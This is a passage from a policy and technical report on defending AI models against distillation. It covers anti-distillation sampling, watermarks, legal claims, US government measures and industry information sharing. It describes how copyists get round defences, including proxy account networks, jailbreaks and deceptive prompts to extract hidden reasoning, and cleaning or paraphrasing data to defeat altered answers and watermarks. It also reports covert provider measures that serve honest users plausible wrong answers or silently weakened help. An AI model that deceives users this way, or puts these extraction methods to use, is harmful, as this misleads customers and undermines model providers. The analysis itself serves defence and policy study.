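Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without first saying what the copyist can do. They describe a copyist by three things:

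- the query budget, which is the total number of requests the copyist can send;
- the data budget, which is the number of different questions the copyist has;
- the interface profile, which is what the API lets a customer send and see.

A copyist who can make 20,000 requests, for example, can ask each of 5,000 questions four times and keep the best answer. Earlier tests of these defences, including those of ADS, DOGe and trace rewriting, assumed that the copyist would ask each question once and train on the unaltered text.

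The researchers then repeated the original ADS experiment with the same models and 5,231 mathematics questions. Cleaning up the collected answers was enough to raise the student's accuracy well above the level originally reported, and it required neither further requests nor knowledge of the defence. They also varied whether a customer could write the opening words of the model's answer, an option that some APIs offer and that Anthropic removed from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards. They concluded that such small, realistic changes can reverse the verdict on ADS.

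ADS still has some use, because cleaning the data takes some effort. But the 40% figure is for a copyist who doesn't clean the data, and the companies accused of distillation have skilled engineers. Researchers have seen other protections, such as those against jailbreaks, work in their first tests and then fail against attackers who adapted. Libon and colleagues also worry that lawmakers could rely on an overrated defence and neglect better ones.

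### Linking the randomness of different accounts

Diao and colleagues propose lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), a defence that doesn't make any individual answer worse. It works quite differently from ADS, despite the similar name.

When software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, it uses random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed give the same answer. LADS chooses the seed by a secret rule:

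1. The provider groups requests with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many times the account has already sent a request from that group.
3. It calculates the seed from the group and the count.

An account that asks about the same subject twice gets a different seed each time, so its answers vary as they normally would. But two accounts that each ask about it for the first time get the same seed, so they get identical answers if they word their questions identically.

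A copyist who sends the same question once from each of 100 accounts would therefore receive the same answer 100 times. In the simplest version of LADS, which ignores what the requests are about, K accounts that each send T requests provide only T independent answers instead of K × T. As a result, the upper bound on the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data grows by a factor of √K, or 10 with 100 accounts.

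The loss is smaller for someone who asks about many different subjects, because each group of requests has its own seeds. LADS would therefore work best against someone who copies one narrow skill through many accounts. Diao and colleagues trained three smaller models on a large Qwen model's outputs in mathematics and programming, and the smaller models did worse when those outputs were generated with LADS than with ordinary sampling.

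For a customer with a single account, the answers follow the same probabilities as before. The drawback is that answers vary less between accounts. If thirty pupils each ask a chatbot the same essay question for the first time, in the same words, they will all receive the same essay. A company that gives each employee a separate account would also lose some variety.

### Comparing the defences

Jiang tested nine versions of simpler defences on one teacher and one student. Some reworded the teacher's answers, some replaced a share of the answers with plausible wrong ones, and others shortened the answers or removed the worked steps. The table gives the strongest version of each defence. The last column is the average share of the teacher's own scores that honest customers would lose.

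| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation, out of 10 | Loss for honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Strong rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The programming test has 164 problems, so the rise from 91.5% to 93.9% amounts to only four problems. Rewording fails because a student model can still learn from a correct solution in different words. It also sometimes broke the teacher's code and cut the teacher's programming score by about a tenth.

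Removing the worked steps was the only change that clearly hurt the student, and it hurt honest customers even more. The teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is odd because Jiang removed the steps after the teacher had finished its solution, so correct final answers should have stayed correct. The filter may often have removed or damaged the answer as well. If so, the student did badly partly because it learned from damaged answers, and the experiment exaggerates both how well hiding the steps protects against copying and how much it harms customers. A hosted reasoning model can hide its reasoning and still give a complete answer.

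Jiang's tables compare each student with one trained on undefended answers, but omit the same model's scores before training. Jiang mentions only that the student trained without worked steps did substantially worse at mathematics than the model had before training. If the model was already good at these tasks, its scores could stay high under most defences. The teacher and student were also both Qwen models, which may make copying easier.

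Liu and colleagues covered more ground in their October 2026 benchmark. They trained copies of a large Qwen model on 1,000 of its answers and tested ten defences, though not every defence against every copying method. The results depended heavily on how the copyist worked:

| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| ADS | Hurt copies made with generated follow-up questions, but had little effect on plain fine-tuning or preference training |
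| DOGe | Mixed results |
| Trace rewriting | Hurt copies more consistently, but only modestly |
| Query detectors | Two of them recognised generated questions, but plain fine-tuning with questions from public collections mostly looked like normal traffic |

The result for ADS on plain fine-tuning looks much worse than the original 40%. The original experiment used long mathematical reasoning, which gives ADS many tokens to alter, whereas Liu and colleagues used a broad mixture of questions, so both results could be right for their own conditions. The detector that compares windows of 1,500 requests had done very well in its developers' own tests, but it was among those that missed the ordinary-looking questions.

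Nobody has tested these defences publicly on a model as large as Claude or GPT-6, or against a campaign with millions of answers. The experiments are more useful for showing that a defence can fail than for predicting how much it would slow down a company like Alibaba.

### Watermarks

A watermark hidden in a model's answers doesn't stop anyone from training on them, but it can give the provider evidence afterwards.

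In a simple watermark, a secret key marks half of the possible tokens at each position as favoured, and the software picks those slightly more often. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 favoured tokens by chance, and would contain 560 or more less than once in 10,000 texts. A student model trained on watermarked text may pick up a weaker preference. If it chose favoured tokens 51% of the time, a tester would need about 36,000 tokens of its writing for similarly strong evidence. Anyone can generate that much text from an open-weight model.

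Researchers had reported that a student model can carry a detectable trace even if only a small part of its training data was watermarked. Liu and colleagues found such traces much less dependable. They tested three ways of marking answers, and none gave a consistent signal across copying methods. One often produced no signal, and another sometimes gave a weaker signal in a student trained on marked answers than in one trained on unmarked answers. A further method, DuFFin, adds no mark but checks whether a suspect model answers special test questions as the original does. It didn't consistently rank copies above unrelated models.

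These copies learned from only 1,000 answers, so a campaign that collects millions might leave a clearer trace. A copyist can try to remove the watermark by rewording the answers before training on them. In one test, this weakened the watermark but also made the copy less capable. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 56% when a program paraphrased the answers, and to 49% when they were translated into French and back. The copy's answers also became much less similar to the original model's.

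The US Treasury's claim to have found American watermarks in Chinese models would be strong evidence if the test rarely flagged unrelated models. The government would have to show this by testing models that were certainly not trained on the marked answers. It would also have to rule out accidental copying from chatbot answers on public websites. Watermarks also have a drawback, since most designs slightly change the model's wording.

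### When the suspicion is wrong

Providers could avoid most of the harm to honest customers by altering answers only for suspected distillers, as the three US agencies advise. Whether this is safe depends on what happens to customers they wrongly suspect.

In the earlier example of a service with 100 million requests a day, the classifier wrongly flags about 100,000 legitimate ones. If the provider blocks them, the customers know something went wrong and can reword the request or complain. If the provider instead replaces 30% of the flagged answers with plausible wrong ones, honest customers receive about 30,000 false answers a day without any warning. Some of those could end up in working software or in advice about medicines.

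Jiang's results suggest that wrong answers might barely hinder a copyist. With 30% wrong answers, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to about 60%, but the student's fell by only about one point. A copyist can also check answers against known solutions and discard the false ones. An ordinary customer usually asks because they don't know the answer, so this defence is likely to harm customers more than copyists.

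Other alterations are less dangerous. A customer can see that a shortened answer is incomplete and ask for the rest. The provider applies LADS to everyone, so it doesn't have to identify suspects. The danger of rewriting the reasoning falls in between, because the answer can stay correct but a customer who uses the reasoning to supervise an agent could be misled about why it acted.

Providers have already made some changes without telling users. Libon and colleagues report that the Claude Code leak showed Anthropic's API adding descriptions of invented tools to some sessions, which they count among the defences against distillation. This presumably affects legitimate developers little, because their agents would rarely need the invented tools.

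Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction on help with developing advanced AI models went further. Its methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations, according to a description by Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic told users when it intervened against distillation, but not when it applied this restriction. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day on a service that handles 100 million.

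*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that the line between developing advanced models and other AI research, including safety research, is very blurred, and that no classifier would draw it perfectly. While the restriction was hidden, a safety researcher whose work the classifier flagged could have published poor results without knowing that the restriction had weakened Claude's answers.

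Secrecy does help against real distillers, because a block alerts them to change their method, while silently altered answers may waste their time and training budget. Providers could limit the harm by altering answers only when they have strong evidence against a whole group of accounts. But they could also ban those accounts, which carries no risk of giving anyone false information. Even an account with strong evidence against it may carry some legitimate requests, because proxy networks mix distillation with other customers' ordinary questions.

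## Law, government action and sharing between companies

A provider that has traced a distillation campaign to a particular company can sue it or ask a government to act. The four main claims under US law are breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, computer misuse and copyright infringement. All four predate chatbots, and courts have not yet established how well they apply to distillation. No large US provider seems to have sued a Chinese developer over distillation, at least in a case that drew press attention.

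### Claims a provider could bring

**Contract.** Customers accept terms when they open an account, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using the models' answers to develop competing models. The provider has to prove that the defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, and that this caused a loss. Using a false name doesn't cancel the agreement, but the provider must show who used it. A company that only bought records of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have agreed to the terms. The loss is also hard to prove, because the provider would have to separate the sales it lost to copying from those it lost to the rival's own work.

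Copyright law can also override a contract claim. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, which collects public web data. He reasoned partly that X was using its terms to control copying that Congress had left to copyright law. A company accused of distillation could make the same argument, though a hosted model's answers are less public than posts on X.

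**Trade secrets.** Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the provider must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it, that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant got it by improper means. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A model's ordinary answers are a weak candidate for protection because any customer can buy them. Its hidden reasoning is a much stronger one, because providers withhold it and copyists have to use deceptive prompts to extract it.

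A very large collection of a model's ordinary answers might also qualify as a trade secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of free insurance quotes could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A company accused of copying a model would probably reply that it had reverse-engineered the model from answers it paid for.

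The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access they have. A company suing under the Act usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who distils a model through a valid account may therefore be breaking only a contract.

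A claim of unauthorised access is stronger once the provider has blocked the copier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found Power Ventures liable because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Alibaba's alleged move to new accounts after a ban looks similar. Using a stolen API key is an even clearer case of unauthorised access.

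**Copyright.** To win an infringement claim, the provider must own a copyright and prove that the defendant copied protected expression. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that US copyright law requires a human author, and most of a model's answers don't have one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give customers any rights that exist in the answers, so the provider usually wouldn't own them.

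A federal judge in Delaware found in 2025 that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using Westlaw's summaries of court decisions to build a competing search tool. But human editors, not an AI model, had written those summaries. Ross appealed.

#### Defendants in China

All of these claims are harder to pursue when the defendant is abroad, mostly for practical reasons. The trade-secret law covers conduct in other countries if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States, and the computer-misuse law covers foreign attacks on American computers. But China does not accept court papers by post, so the provider has to send them through a government office, which can take many months. Chinese law also forbids companies to give a foreign court data stored in China without official approval, and the training records, which would be the best evidence of distillation, are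 probably stored there.

An American company that won a lawsuit against a Chinese one might not collect any money. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, but no treaty obliges them to. A US court could more easily put pressure on Alibaba, which has shareholders and business in the United States, than on a start-up with nothing there. US prosecutors would also have trouble bringing defendants to trial, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty.

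A provider that sued could also face demands from the defendant to reveal how it detected the campaign, and perhaps what its own models were trained on. This may be one reason providers have preferred bans, public reports and appeals to the government.

### US government action

The US government had imposed no sanctions for distillation by early December 2026, but it had restricted Chinese developers in other ways. Several bills were pending in Congress.

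| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee on 22 April; not law |
| 23 April | White House memo on distillation | Policy statement, not binding on companies |
| 8 September | Advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | Voluntary advice |
| October | Order against DeepSeek on federal civilian agencies' systems | In force |
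| 22 October | AI Cyber Defense Act | Sent to a House committee |
| 16 November | Commerce Department rule on overseas computing power | In force since 19 November |
| 23 November | Trade restrictions on seven companies, including an Alibaba unit | Imposed over suspected chip diversion |
| 3 December | Three bills on chip exports | Leaders agreed to add them to the annual defence bill, which had not passed |

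#### The memo and the advisory

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, sent the April memo to federal agencies. He accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The memo committed the administration to four things, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out:

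- telling US AI companies about attempted campaigns, including who was involved and how they worked;
- helping companies coordinate their defences;
- developing best practices with industry;
- exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The last promise in the memo was the vaguest. The Next Web pointed out that the memo announced no sanctions and that its effect would depend on later action. The next day, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

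In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter answers for suspected distillers, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. The last recommendation is probably the hardest to carry out because it depends on cooperation between competitors.

#### The bills

Representative Bill Huizenga's model-theft bill would require the government to identify, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the foreign entities that had carried out extraction attacks and those that had run fraudulent account networks for them. The government would publish their names, report to Congress a month later and update the report every year for three years. Even if the bill had become law in December 2026, the first findings would not have been due until June 2027.

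A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American firms generally need a licence to send technology to a listed company. The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze a company's US property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Just Security argues that this discretion is useful because the government can offer not to use these powers if a company stops, but the discretion would also let the government do nothing.

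Listing a company would make it harder for that company to buy American chips, but would not by itself stop someone from querying Claude through a proxy network. Freezing the company's property would have wider effects, because it could disrupt payments and hosting and would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on the company's open-weight models.

In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Just Security had thought it might be added to the annual defence bill. However, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, the three measures that congressional leaders agreed to add all concern chips and the machines that make them. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats,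 who won both chambers in November, will set the agenda in the next Congress.

The milder AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the agency would have to publish the standards within a year of completing them but would have no deadline for completing them.

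#### Trade restrictions

By June, a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government still had not listed any company for distillation.

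The Alibaba unit that the Commerce Department listed in November is based in Singapore. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that the department cited the risk that the unit would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba denies ever having done so. Because the listing concerned chip diversion, it is not a finding on Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba copied Claude.

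The department's November rule could make distillation less useful, though it doesn't mention distillation as an offence either. Anyone copying a model still needs computing power to train on its answers, and Chinese developers had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires operators to get a licence for such rentals above a threshold roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already provided these services have 90 days to get one.

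Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. The report also attributes delays at Moonshot and Zhipu partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is some of the first evidence from sources close to the accused companies that the safeguards work. But developers miss deadlines for many reasons, and Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November.

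#### China's possible countermeasures

China could respond to sanctions with a 2021 law that lets its government freeze the assets of people and organisations that help carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory. The law also lets Chinese companies sue them in Chinese courts. An American cloud company with business in China could then be penalised in the United States for serving Moonshot or sued in China for refusing to.

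Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced AI models, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. The committees present this as a way to profit from foreign dependence on Chinese models, not as an announced response to the distillation dispute.

### What companies share

The three US agencies say Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single company can see the whole campaign. Suppose a proxy network has 100 accounts with each of three providers, and each account sends 20 requests a day. Each provider sees only 2,000 requests a day, from accounts that look like individual customers with modest usage. If one provider discovers that its 100 accounts share a payment card, it can ban them, but the network can move the work to the other two.

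One provider could share a coded version of a card number, and others could look for the same code in their own records without seeing anyone's conversations. Providers can also usefully exchange network addresses, the wording of repeated prompts and descriptions of new extraction methods. Cloud platforms can add billing records that a model's developer may lack.

As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot began to use models from Google and Meta, according to an unnamed source in the Reuters report. A warning from Anthropic and OpenAI could have shown Google and Meta what to look for, though it would not have stopped the move.

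AI companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April that the three had recently begun sharing information to detect distillation. Just Security cited an April Bloomberg report that the sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed.

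The government can contribute intelligence that no company could collect, and can pass warnings between rivals that are reluctant to talk directly. The model-theft bill would create a voluntary, confidential way for companies to report campaigns. The House China committee has also recommended an information-sharing centre set up with the government's help.

#### The limits of competition law

US competition law bars companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When companies exchange information, courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Telling a rival which payment cards belong to a fraudulent network would probably be legal. Exchanging prices or plans for new models would be much riskier legally, as would jointly deciding to stop serving an aggregator that also competes with the providers.

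A Just Security article argues that narrow sharing of information about distillation would survive a legal challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will probably slow it down without clearer guidance. Its author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue a joint statement. The two agencies issued one in 2014 on sharing ordinary cybersecurity information, and Congress followed with a legal exemption in 2015. That exemption was not written for distillation and was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

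Competition law also protects customers from losing access to every leading American model at once because of one provider's mistake. This could happen if one provider wrongly linked an honest business to a proxy network and the others copied its decision. Each provider should therefore treat a warning as a reason to check its own records, and make its own decision about a ban.

### Who learns from whom

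American AI developers complain about others training on their work, but they face many accusations of using other people's material without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* calls the complaints ironic.

The usual reply is that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts, while American developers mostly trained on text that anyone could read. The difference is real, but it concerns how a company gets the material, not whether it may learn from it. American developers have not always obtained their material lawfully either. In 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

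By the same reasoning, the case against distillation is strongest where copyists lied, used stolen keys or broke through protections, and much weaker against a developer that trains on chatbot answers it finds on public websites. Johnson (2026) also notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that ownership of the data in AI systems is far from settled.

American companies also build on Chinese models. The Composer 2 model in Cursor, a programming tool now owned by SpaceX, is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families. The Chinese developers had published the weights for others to use, so these companies didn't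 need fraudulent accounts.

This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it complicates the claim that distillation only harms the United States. If Kimi contains abilities copied from Claude, Cursor and its customers have benefited from them too. The House committees object only to unauthorised distillation, and want to reduce this dependence by giving American developers of open-weight models "lawful access" to leading US models for training.

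### The accusers' interests

Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions that slow Chinese AI development. Its accusations help the case for such restrictions, and participants in the policy debate have connected distillation with export restrictions. In its memo *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS asks the government to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

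A critique published by Fudan University in Shanghai treats distillation as a pretext for a new round of technology controls. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading companies. Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months later, so he isn't a neutral judge.

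Anthropic has a commercial motive, but its accusations may still be true. The motive is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, which Anthropic has mostly not published. It is also a reason to judge the proposed remedies separately from the accusations. Someone could believe every accusation and still think chip controls are a poor response, because they also affect Chinese developers that have copied nothing.

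### How broadly to define the offence

A law against distillation could easily cover too much, since developers use the technique every day. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concern that the model-theft bill relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. Companies write these terms and can change them at any time, so they could in effect widen a federal offence.

The critics propose a narrower definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. This definition would cover most of what Anthropic alleges, but not a researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand answers from an ordinary account. It might also miss a company that buys conversations from a data vendor, unless the law covered buyers who knew about the fraud.

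They also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, so that the government doesn't just repeat what the companies' rivals have told it. Supporters of the bill can reply that its regular reports would give the public more evidence than it has now. Just Security makes a version of this argument and says the reports should examine how much each company depends on distillation. But a report can, like the September advisory, name a company without showing how the government reached its conclusion.

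The bill targets entities in countries such as China and Russia, so its sanctions would pose little risk to an American university. The risk is greater for Chinese academics and for foreign researchers who work with them. 何 reports calls for explicit protection of open-source development and safety research. Such a clause would do little to weaken the law if the law applied only to cases involving fraud, because few researchers need thousands of false accounts for an experiment.
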